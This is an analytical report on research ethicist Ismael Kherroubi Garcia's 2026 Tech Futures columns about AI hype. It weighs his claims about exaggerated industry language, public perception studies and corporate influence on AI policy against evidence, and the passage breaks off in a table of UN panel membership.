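# Ismael Kherroubi Garcia on AI hype and public understanding

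## Who Kherroubi Garcia is and what he has written about hype

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia is a research ethics specialist in the United Kingdom who writes about how technology companies talk about artificial intelligence (AI). He runs a consultancy, Kairoi, and founded the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Network (RAIN). From February to June 2026 he wrote nine of the ten instalments of *Tech Futures*, an opinion column that RAIN produces with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI. He thinks AI companies exaggerate the dangers as well as the benefits of their products, and that this misleads the public and gives the companies power over AI policy.

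Such exaggeration is usually called hype. Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits, as when a system is said to "think" or "understand". In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that this language works as hype when it serves to "systematically misrepresent, distort, or exaggerate the capacities of computational systems". Many of the claims Kherroubi Garcia objects to in his columns are about the future, so this report uses a slightly wider definition. AI hype is any claim or wording that overstates what AI systems can do or how certain their future is.

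Under this definition, only overstatements count as hype, so a true claim isn't hype even if a company profits from it. Because the systems keep improving, a claim can be hype when an executive first makes it and accurate a few years later. Hype also doesn't require lying. LaCroix and colleagues say that language can work strategically without any intention to deceive, as long as its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it. In his June 2026 column in *Tech Futures*, Kherroubi Garcia is less cautious about motive and treats the companies' warnings about their own products as a deliberate way to manufacture trust.

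Academics have begun to study hype in its own right. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that some call the new field "Hype Studies". Kherroubi Garcia came to the subject from research administration and has contributed a series of short opinion pieces.

### Ethics review and the demand for evidence

In his CV, Kherroubi Garcia lists a business degree from the University of Alicante, a job in financial products at Bloomberg, and human resources posts at the Art Fund and the Royal Opera House. In October 2019 he joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as a recruitment officer. He managed its research ethics committee from April 2020 to January 2022, though in another version of the CV he gives his title as "Ethics Research Assistant" and the end date as December 2021. During the same period he studied for a master's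 in philosophy of the social sciences at the London School of Economics, which he finished in 2022 with a dissertation on research groups that combine several disciplines.

A research ethics committee considers the ethical implications of research. Its traditional task is to protect the people and animals that researchers study, but UKRIO's *What is a Research Ethics Committee?* explains that committees now also support researchers and promote research integrity. At the Turing, Kherroubi Garcia designed a new questionnaire for researchers and a new process for the committee. He did the initial review of every application and then brought the research teams together to discuss their work. The projects included a COVID app for the health service and an observatory for online harms.

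Reviewers look at a study's design as well as its consent forms and confidentiality, though they do not assess its methods in detail. According to *Understanding research ethics*, a summary of a webinar for academics, "poor design and flawed methodology invariably result in unethical research". This is because a study that cannot answer its own question inconveniences its participants, or puts them at risk, for nothing.

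AI has made this work harder to organise. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues note in *Ethics Review of AI research* that review bodies increasingly have to assess AI projects across fields from biomedicine to education. Kherroubi Garcia helped to design workshops on this problem and wrote a mock research proposal for them, as part of a joint project that led to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). The project produced six mock proposals that students and researchers can use to practise spotting ethical problems.

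His later impatience with AI companies plausibly came from this job, though that is an inference and not his own account. In ethics review, a researcher who promises a benefit has to explain to people outside the project how the study could deliver it and what could go wrong. A product launch has no such stage, and someone who spent almost two years reading applications would notice the difference. But the same background could instead have made him sympathetic to people who worry about future AI systems. Ethics committees ask for precautions before any harm has happened, which is roughly what those people want governments to do.

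The contributor notes in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* trace Kherroubi Garcia's advocacy of "epistemic humility", a readiness to admit the limits of what one knows, to his master's research in philosophy on how disciplines work together.

### From data science to hype

In 2020 Kherroubi Garcia wrote "Challenging Power in Data Science" for the Turing's blog and an introduction to research ethics for The Turing Way, an open handbook on data science. In 2021 he gave a talk on data science, meaning and diversity, and published an essay under nearly the same title in the online magazine *Towards Data Science*. That year he also co-presented a talk on participatory science and "human kinds", the philosopher Ian Hacking's term for categories that change the people they classify. His introduction to digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical object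 or system) followed in 2022. None of his early titles includes the word "hype".

He set up Kairoi, a consultancy whose early clients included Mozilla and the NHS Health Research Authority, in August 2022. Kairoi is the plural of an ancient Greek word for the opportune moment.

By July 2023, Kherroubi Garcia was discussing hype. In an interview for Torchbox's *Building a responsible culture of AI Innovation* (2023), he described AI as a powerful range of technologies with significant limitations. He said a responsible culture is about "understanding what AI tools are and can effectively do". He added that some companies "have sought to produce a sense of panic around developments in AI", and that the remedy was for developers to keep the public well informed by involving it throughout. The interview contains much of his later argument, but it doesn't discuss policy and mentions the companies'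 motives only briefly. At the time, he was advising charities on how to adopt AI sensibly. He did not oppose the tools, and Kairoi had just published a template policy meant to help staff get the most out of ChatGPT safely.

RAIN is part of the same work. It is one of the networks led by Fellows of the RSA, a British charity founded in 1754. It aims to inform the responsible development and governance of AI while welcoming "diverse voices" and reducing inequalities.

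Kherroubi Garcia edited *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 7)* with Renjie Butalid and Connor Wright. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) released the report, which grew out of its partnership with Kairoi, on 4 November 2025, with 48 essays by 58 contributors. MAIEI's press release presented it as a call for a shift "from hype to accountability", and Butalid argued in the foreword that AI governance is at its core about power. Kherroubi Garcia, by then MAIEI's editorial manager, also co-wrote a summary for general readers, which describes a widening gap between the people who build AI systems and the people who live with the results (Wright, Kherroubi Garcia and Baritugo, 2025).

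### The *Tech Futures* column

*Tech Futures* began three months later. Its premise, according to the editor's note to the June column, is that people should rely on careful scientific work, and not on technology executives, to learn about AI. Kherroubi Garcia wrote nine of the ten instalments from February to June in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's archive, and Sarah Ruth and Marion Meyers wrote the other.

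| Date (2026) | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Co-opting Research and Education | Hostility to science among technology executives, and their push into education |
| 16 February | Diversity of Thought and Experience: The UN's Scientific Panel on AI | The United Nations' expert panel and the value of varied backgrounds |
| 2 March | The threat of AI-generated code to the world's digital infrastructure | Risks from software that AI writes |
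| 16 March | The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech: Part I | A comparison of technology companies with the fossil fuel industry |
| 30 March | The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech: Part II | The same comparison, continued |
| 13 April | AI For and Against Knowledge | How AI can serve knowledge and damage it |
| 28 April | Crafting Participatory Tech Futures | Public participation in shaping technology |
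| 11 May | Better Imagination for Better Tech Futures | The need to imagine other directions for technology |
| 26 May | Introducing the Resist List | Ruth and Meyers present the AI Resist List, on which Ruth worked as a copywriter |
| 8 June | At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt | Company warnings about AI as a marketing strategy |

The column appeared fortnightly for four months and then seems to have stopped. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute listed nothing newer than the June piece in mid-August 2026, and its website still featured that piece as the latest instalment in late November.

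The premise is reasonable as a rule of thumb, since an executive with shares to sell has an obvious reason to distort the truth. But it is hard to apply because "science" and "industry" overlap: companies employ many AI researchers and publish much of the research. Even Luccioni, one of the scholars whose definition of hype appears above, works for an AI company, Hugging Face. A reader who follows the column's advice still has to judge each piece of evidence by how its authors obtained it.

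### The two communities, and effective altruism

Kherroubi Garcia is part of the AI ethics community, whose researchers and campaigners are concerned mainly with present harms, fairness, labour and corporate power. In his launch column in *Tech Futures* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026), he points to two of the community's academic venues, the FAccT conference and the journal *AI and Ethics*, as places where scholars challenge the stories executives tell.

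The AI safety community is concerned mainly with preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control. People in AI ethics often distrust it, partly because many of its members work for the companies that build the most capable systems. The boundary between the two fields is blurry, and many researchers care about both sets of problems, but there is enough tension that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute planned an essay on it. The institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors* (2026) describes the shared vocabulary of responsible AI as "splintering" across safety, rights, labour and other causes.

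Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Its adherents support causes such as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. Kherroubi Garcia describes it more narrowly, as the view that the well-being of future generations should guide what people do today. That is closer to longtermism, one strand of the movement, and effective altruists who focus on global health might not recognise the description. Longtermism matters to him because of its link with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Many effective altruists think such a system could threaten humanity's survival. Kherroubi Garcia calls this threat "speculative" and says it inspired the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

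### The argument in outline

Kherroubi Garcia argues in his columns that hype confuses people about what AI is and what it can do. In his view, this confusion gives AI companies authority, because they appear to be the ones who understand the technology, and that authority gives them influence over policy.

Kherroubi Garcia begins his discussion of confusion with the term itself. "Artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when it named an academic research field. It now also covers a wide range of techniques and commercial products, and he says this "new ambiguity" lets large technology companies exploit people's uncertainty. LaCroix and colleagues would dispute the word "new". John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term, chose it to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop, and on their account the gap between the everyday meaning of "intelligence" and the actual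 systems has existed ever since. Kherroubi Garcia's argument largely holds, because companies can exploit an old ambiguity as well as a new one. But it is awkward for the column's premise that researchers were the first to benefit from the ambiguity.

Kherroubi Garcia explains most fully in his June column how confusion gives companies authority. When a company announces that its product is dangerous, he argues, it presents itself as the only party competent to handle it. Because the technology is complex and, by the company's account, advancing ever faster, outsiders feel unable to object. The weak point in this argument is that companies might also have authority because they built the systems and know more about them than most officials do.

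The last step involves regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to control. The launch column introduces the idea through a podcast in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked what purpose it serves when executives and "PhDs" describe doomsday scenarios to governments. One of his interviewers suggested that large companies may want regulations that new competitors cannot survive. Kherroubi Garcia reports this exchange, then observes that Huang is himself a chief executive with a narrative to sell.

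According to the editor's note on the June column, talk of danger instead "helps keep regulators at bay". Either outcome would leave the companies in charge, but a company that wants to shut out competitors should lobby for demanding rules, while one that wants to keep regulators away should lobby against them. Evidence for one version can therefore count against the other.

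## How exaggerated language shapes what the public believes about AI

Kherroubi Garcia thinks a confused public gives the companies whatever kind of influence over policy they are after. His columns give many examples of confusing language but almost no measurements of how it affects the people who hear it. Only some of his examples are claims. "PhD level" is a claim about a product, and tests can show it to be wrong, but "the cloud" is only a name, and a company that pays for a cheerful film about robots hasn't claimed anything.

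### One name for chatbots and protein science

The broadest example is the term "AI". In his launch column, *Co-opting Research and Education* (2026), Kherroubi Garcia points out that some researchers still try to reproduce human abilities in machines, while others use AI techniques as tools in biology, quantum mechanics and materials science. Companies also sell chatbots as "AI". Someone who reads that "AI" has solved a problem in biology may give a chatbot some of the credit, although the two systems might have little in common.

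He explains this difference in *AI For and Against Knowledge* (2026). In the 1960s the chemist Margaret Dayhoff and her co-authors compiled an atlas of protein sequences (the order of the amino acids in each protein) and put it on punched cards so that computers could analyse it. Comparing sequences was medically useful because a single changed amino acid can cause a disease such as sickle-cell anaemia. The atlas wasn't AI, but it laid the foundation for using computers in the life sciences, and by 2021 Google DeepMind had used AI to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Kherroubi Garcia says there is "no doubt" that AI is valuable for understanding the world, and he expects science to benefit from it for years.

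Kherroubi Garcia's counterexample is Wikipedia. On 20 March 2026, the volunteer editors of the English-language edition voted to prohibit the use of large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own prose or use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias. Since late 2023, volunteers had been cleaning up machine-generated material, including fake citations, imitation period paintings and entire articles about fortresses that never existed. A chatbot user can produce such an article in moments, but a volunteer then has to check whether the fortress existed.

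Kherroubi Garcia overstates the gap when he concludes that commercial LLMs are "a far cry" from the AI that life scientists use. DeepMind belongs to Google, one of the companies he criticises, and its protein system relied on attention, a mathematical technique also central to LLMs.

It would be better to draw the line by how easily someone can check the output. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but Wikipedia's editors have no such program for checking claims about fortresses. Kherroubi Garcia's worry about chatbots still applies under this distinction, since most chatbot answers come without a checker.

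### "PhD level" and "powerful AI"

In the launch column, Kherroubi Garcia compares statements by three chief executives. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than Nobel laureates in most of the fields that matter. In 2025, the heads of the companies behind Grok and ChatGPT said their chatbots worked at "PhD level". Kherroubi Garcia sees all three statements as part of a fight by large technology companies against science.

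The original statements include a forecast and two claims made at product launches. Amodei's phrase comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he was defining a system that did not exist yet. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Launching Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk said it was better than PhD level in every subject, at least on academic questions. A month later, Sam Altman launched GPT-5 and compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any topic.

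The comparison was more modest at first. When OpenAI announced its model o1-preview in September 2024, it said the model's next update performed about as well as PhD students on difficult benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) in physics, chemistry and biology. Within a year, executives were describing general expertise rather than test scores.

LaCroix and colleagues call this kind of slippage "glosslighting", which means using a word for its everyday associations while keeping a narrow technical definition to fall back on. One of their examples is "reasoning". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* popularised a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning. "PhD level" fits the pattern, because customers imagine a colleague with a doctorate,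 while an executive who is challenged can point to benchmark scores. Those scores come from tests with known answers, which don't measure the original research that universities award doctorates for.

The idea of a fight with science is less convincing, because an executive who wanted to belittle scientists would hardly choose a PhD as the highest praise for a product. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found that promoters presented chatbots as models of knowledge when they are models of language. Borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Bareis argues that people who hype a technology aren't exactly lying, because they don't much care whether what they say is true. On that view, "PhD level" is ordinary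 sales talk that uses scientists as a convenient standard of comparison.

### Brains, clouds and optimistic films

In *Better Imagination for Better Tech Futures* (2026), Kherroubi Garcia complains that companies market AI as "powerful robots from movies" and briefly objects to flimsy comparisons between its equations and the human brain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made such a comparison when he said it was only a matter of time before AI could do everything humans can, because "the brain is a biological computer". In The Star's *The human brain doesn't learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025), a cognitive neuroscience researcher calls this view dangerously wrong. The researcher worries less about people misunderstanding AI than about them misunderstanding their own brains, as earlier generations did when they likened the brain to a clock or a switchboard.

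The comparison has some basis. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built an early mathematical model of an artificial neuron on what physiologists then knew about real ones, and AI and brain research have borrowed each other's terms ever since. In *Anthropomorphising machines and computerising minds*, Floridi and Nobre (2024) argue that this heavy borrowing has led AI researchers to describe computers as brains with psychological properties. But the resemblance isn't enough to support Sutskever's conclusion. If the brain is a computer, then some machine could in principle do what a brain does. That wouldn't show when such a machine will arrive or whether present methods will lead to it.

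Nobody takes "the cloud" literally, but Kherroubi Garcia argues in *The Fossil Fuels Playbook for Big Tech: Part II* (2026) that the word makes an industry of mines and immense data centres sound in tune with nature. Telecommunications companies used the metaphor for their networks in the 1980s, so it can't have begun as a disguise for AI, though it might still work as one. His evidence is an analogy with "natural gas", which 77% of respondents in a survey of 4,600 Americans viewed favourably. Far fewer felt that way about methane, although natural gas is mostly methane. This is decent evidence that a name can change attitudes, but he has no similar survey about the cloud. He also quotes the US standards institute NIST, which concedes that "cloud computing" means different things to different people. That shows the term is vague, which is a different problem from hiding the industry's mines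 and data centres.

In Part I of the same column (2026), he discusses Google's involvement in fiction. Google runs a film project called 100 Zeros with Range Media Partners, and its first short, *Sweetwater*, came out in 2025. Through 100 Zeros and the prize foundation XPrize, Google has also launched a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction. Kherroubi Garcia compares this to the films that oil companies once paid for.

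Fiction may influence how people see AI. In their research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) say that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as nearly human. But an optimistic story doesn't overstate what any real system can do, so it isn't hype in the sense used here. It also competes with a great many films about killer robots. The stronger complaint is that audiences may not realise who is paying for the story.

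### Courses written by the companies

One of Kherroubi Garcia's two worries about education is that AI tools undermine learning. In support, he quotes a January 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD warned that students who skip the "productive struggle" may finish tasks faster and understand less. But it said the risk of laziness and disengagement arises when the tools have no clear teaching purpose. Kherroubi Garcia leaves out this condition when he writes of "shiny AI tools that undermine the learning process".

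Kherroubi Garcia also worries that technology companies are writing the AI lessons. He says they produce 60% of the free content on the AI Skills Hub, a UK government website that directs people to AI training. The government expanded the Hub on 28 January 2026, six days before his column, and the OECD lists 23 major technology companies as partners. His 60% figure is plausible, but it depends heavily on the courses included. The trade association techUK counted 14 courses in the new AI Skills Boost programme, all developed by industry. PwC UK, which designed the Hub with a government agency, put the whole catalogue at more than 660. The free beginner courses that FE Week listed came from Amazon and Google, but also from the Alan Turing Institute, Kherroubi Garcia's former employer.

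Officials assessed the new courses against a benchmark of basic AI skills for work, as Smith explained in *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a post for the government body Skills England. This should identify courses that teach too little, but it may miss one that teaches the right skills without explaining when not to use AI. Companies promote AI, and so does the UK government, which announced the expansion with a promise of up to £140 billion in extra output a year. Smith's post mentions £400 billion by 2030.

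The courses can't have shaped many opinions so far. According to PwC UK, just over 2,000 people registered in the Hub's first seven months, against a government target of 10 million trained workers by 2030. Those workers may also be harder to win over than Kherroubi Garcia fears. Tech Policy Press' *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all* points out that the Hub itself hosts government research in which people say they avoid AI because they mistrust the companies.

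### Does the wording change what people think?

All of this assumes that language changes beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this assumption. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit English-speaking US residents with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained.

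Four groups read neutral articles about either LLMs or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each technology, the researchers prepared two versions with the same content but different wording. In the human-like version, for example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". To test whether a single sitting could change anyone's mind, the researchers had a fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about severe dangers from AI.

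The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether its effect on society is good or bad. They used Bayes factors to compare how likely the data were if the wording had an effect and if it had none. With both technologies combined, the data for 12 of the 13 outcomes were about four to nine times as likely if the wording had no effect. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

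Among people who read about LLMs, opinions of AI's effect on society rose by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale, whichever version they read. Among those who read about dangers, opinions fell by an average of 0.40 points, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32.

So people can change their minds in one sitting, but human-like wording didn't make them do it. This counts against critics who blame words like "thinks" and "understands" for public confusion. Hou and colleagues caution that their participants were younger than the general population, and that one session can't reveal the effect of reading such language every day for years. The result is also weaker for LLMs alone, where the evidence favoured no effect on seven of the 13 outcomes. When the researchers repeated that analysis assuming any real effects were half as large, only two outcomes still showed more than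 weak evidence of no effect. The study could easily have missed a small effect on each reader, which could still matter across a whole population.

The experiment weakens Kherroubi Garcia's argument less than it seems to, because he objects mainly to claims and hardly at all to verbs. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the claims the same. Both LLM versions included OpenAI's comparison between its model and PhD students, and the reading test included a question about it. If that comparison misled readers, it misled both groups, so the experiment could not have detected the effect. To test his argument, researchers would have to vary the claim itself, for instance by telling some readers that a chatbot works at PhD level and giving others its test scores and typical failures. Readers' strong reaction to the danger articles suggests that such a difference in content could matter, but it doesn't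 show that exaggeration in particular does.

Confusion about AI may have other causes. Freire and colleagues think that people see a mind in an LLM largely because it produces fluent language, which until recently only people could do, and that knowing it is a computer program may not be enough to change that impression. Nearly 89% of Hou's participants had already used a chatbot. If Freire and colleagues are right, those conversations probably shaped their opinions more than any press release did. The press may also be more careful than critics assume. Digital Journal describes an Iowa State University study which found that news writers rarely use language that strongly humanizes AI.

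Bareis asserts that non-specialists are "highly influenced" by how companies and the media present chatbots. That may be true, but Bareis studied what promoters and journalists published, not what audiences came to believe. Kherroubi Garcia's argument has the same gap. He shows that companies make inflated claims, and it is reasonable to suspect that some people believe them, but it is not known how many do or how much of their confusion comes from the companies.

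### Which claims were exaggerated

On exam-style problems, "PhD level" had some support before Musk and Altman used it. Besides the science benchmarks, OpenAI reported in its o1-preview announcement that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for earlier models. Hou and colleagues gave their participants an edited version of this announcement.

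The phrase was an exaggeration as a description of a worker. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

Musk and Altman had spoken only a few months earlier. They exaggerated if they meant that their chatbots could replace people with doctorates, but their claim was defensible if they meant only that the chatbots could answer exam questions at that level.

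Kherroubi Garcia was wrong to treat Amodei's forecast as the same kind of statement, because what chatbots could do in 2025 doesn't refute a prediction about a later system. A forecast can still be hype if it overstates how certain the future is, but Amodei allowed that his "powerful AI" might take much longer than he hoped. Sutskever was less cautious. His claim that AI will eventually do everything humans can is still unresolved, and "only a matter of time" expresses more certainty than anyone can justify.

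## How hype gives companies influence over AI policy, and his alternative

Sutskever's "only a matter of time" is an example of what Kherroubi Garcia calls the AI inevitability narrative, the story that nobody can change AI's present course, so society can only adapt. In his column on imagination, Kherroubi Garcia writes that nobody knows what form a godlike AI would take or when it would arrive, but "everybody with a financial stake is adamant that it is coming". He thinks AI companies gain political power as well as customers from this story.

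### From inevitability to influence

Kherroubi Garcia's argument, spread over several columns, is roughly that if nobody can change AI's course, a government has no reason to ask whether it wants the technology, only how to prepare for it. To prepare, officials need experts. AI companies build the systems, so officials assume they also understand how those systems affect society. Officials then ask the companies which rules to write, and the companies suggest rules that suit themselves.

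Calling AI "inevitable" can mean that it will keep getting more capable or that people must accept it in their schools and workplaces. In *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), Duarte, Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues argue that talk of inevitability presents technology "as advancing independently from human activity and interests". This is a good argument against the claim that people must accept AI at work, since Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use it. It is weaker against forecasts about capability, because AI has improved quickly for years and the strike did nothing to slow it. Someone who expects more progress may well be right, and can still think that chatbots don't belong in classrooms.

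Kherroubi Garcia also objects that the money going into data centres could pay for more urgent things. He adds that the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, has roots in eugenics because it implies a ranking of human abilities. Even if he is right about the idea's origins, they have little bearing on whether governments should take advice from AI companies.

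Kherroubi Garcia's objection to the companies' expertise is more useful. He says that deferring to them assumes "a purely technical notion of AI", as if the systems did not operate in a society. An engineer can explain how a model calculates a risk score, but is unlikely to know what happens to a family when a welfare office relies on it. In ACM FAccT's 2026 conference programme, the organisers of a session on welfare warn that automated systems can exclude people entitled to support. They planned to learn from organised resistance in Colombia, France, India and Poland.

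Some questions about AI are technical, though. Finding out whether a model can break into a computer network requires testing it, often with access that only the developer can grant. For such questions, officials need the company's information but not its opinion on what the law should be. Kherroubi Garcia's objection is strongest against officials who rely on a company for both.

It is also unclear how much hype adds to companies' influence over policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and an industry that knows much more than its regulator. All three apply to AI, and none depends on hype. To show that exaggeration matters, Kherroubi Garcia would need evidence that officials defer more to companies that exaggerate, but he offers none.

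### What oil companies and AI companies did with research

In two columns from March 2026, he instead offers the fossil fuel industry as a precedent, comparing it with large technology companies. He discusses the cloud metaphor, company-funded fiction, and how both industries have influenced research and policy.

In the 1940s the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, set up a Smoke and Fumes Committee whose members included Esso and Shell. Oil companies used the committee to lead research on fossil fuels for about two decades. According to Kherroubi Garcia, the industry learned what carbon emissions do to the environment and kept that knowledge from climate scientists and governments.

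His main parallel is Google, which in 2020 introduced a review of research papers on "sensitive topics". That year a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In December Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Kherroubi Garcia writes that Google fired her for defending the paper.

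Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, gave staff a different account. He said the authors had submitted the paper without waiting for internal review, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had told Google she would leave unless it met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned.

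Whichever account is right, Google objected to the paper's content, which shows that a company can put pressure on its own researchers. Gebru and her co-authors still published it at FAccT in 2021, whereas the oil industry's findings stayed private for much longer. The paper became one of the best-known criticisms of language models.

Kherroubi Garcia also compares the Smoke and Fumes Committee with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 with academic and non-profit members. He says some of those members came to feel they were there to make the effort look legitimate. That may be so, but the comparison is weak because the Partnership has outside members and the committee was a closed industry group. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which publishes his column, lists the Partnership as a partner on its website.

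*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature, offers better evidence of influence. It reports that 70% of new AI PhDs from universities in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Google researchers co-wrote 167 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and seven of the 12 members of the conference's 2025 board had company affiliations. Large technology companies have also sponsored FAccT.

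These figures show that companies are present throughout the field, but they don't prove that companies distort its results. A company can influence a field without distorting results, by choosing which questions its researchers work on, and this is a more plausible danger than companies hiding their findings. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues argue that companies have pushed the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems, which favour whoever has the most data and computing power.

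The analogy fails most clearly on secrecy. AI companies often publicise the dangers of their products, including alarming results from their own tests, whereas the oil companies in his account kept quiet. Kherroubi Garcia regards the warnings as another route to influence, but publicising danger is a different strategy from hiding it. He could narrow the comparison to harms that are happening now. Gebru's paper covered issues such as energy use and bias, and Google wanted both treated more favourably. A company might talk freely about future catastrophes while softening research on its current electricity use. This narrower comparison is worth investigating, though one dispute from 2020 can't establish it.

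### Access to governments

Kherroubi Garcia compares the AI industry's influence on policy to that of the fossil fuel industry, which had more than 5,000 lobbyists at United Nations climate summits between 2021 and 2024. For AI, he points to a 2023 White House meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of technology companies. President Joe Biden told them he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society". At Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, many of the industry's leaders stood behind the new president. Kherroubi Garcia adds that the industry's budget for lobbying against regulation in the European Union grew by 50% over four years.

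Biden's remark is a nearly perfect example of officials turning to the people who build AI. The other examples show that companies had access and tried to influence policy, which is easier to document than whether they succeeded. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 despite the lobbying, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the act's main requirements. The executives' appearance beside two very different presidents also suggests an ordinary explanation, that large companies seek access to whoever governs. Oil companies gained such access without claiming that their product would soon have godlike powers.

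### Industry influence in 2026

Events in the United States since he wrote those columns test his argument better, because legislators had to choose between actual rules. The strongest evidence for his argument is a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organisations evaluating models would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

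Anthropic did write the law it wanted to be regulated by, which is roughly what Kherroubi Garcia says companies do. But outsiders understood the draft well enough to criticise it in detail, and Anthropic made some concessions. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people worried about AI safety, whom Kherroubi Garcia tends to see as helping to spread the companies' story.

Two states have meanwhile passed laws of their own. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A critic could see the industry's influence in so small a penalty. Illinois went further in July 2026. According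 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. This requirement suggests that Illinois legislators think people other than its developers can understand AI.

The November midterm elections are harder to interpret. Cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million, largely through super PACs, which are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning. In nine of them, the side these groups supported had lost. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In a later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White points out that the groups were undefeated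 only in races where their candidates were never in danger.

Most of the money in the competitive races was probably crypto money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the largest AI network, Leading the Future, had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October. The network got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive or investors in the company. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A rival network, Public First, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

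But Republicans did badly overall, as Democrats won both houses of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes this partly to voters' anger about data centres, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The New York congressional race of Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, was more clearly about AI. The two AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, though he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

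These events are evidence that the industry doesn't control AI policy, though it could still have a great deal of influence and often have to fight for it. An election can't test his explanation of that influence, because super PACs can buy advertisements whether or not anyone believes that AI is inevitable.

### Who should be the experts instead

Kherroubi Garcia's most concrete suggestion for who should advise governments instead of companies is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members took up their appointments on 12 February 2026. In *Diversity of Thought and Experience* (2026), he welcomes the panel and checks the UN's description of it. The UN counted 37 countries based on where members come from, and he counted again based on where they live.

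| | Members by origin | Members by residence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 9 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Austria | 1 | 2 |
| All African countries | 8 | 3 |

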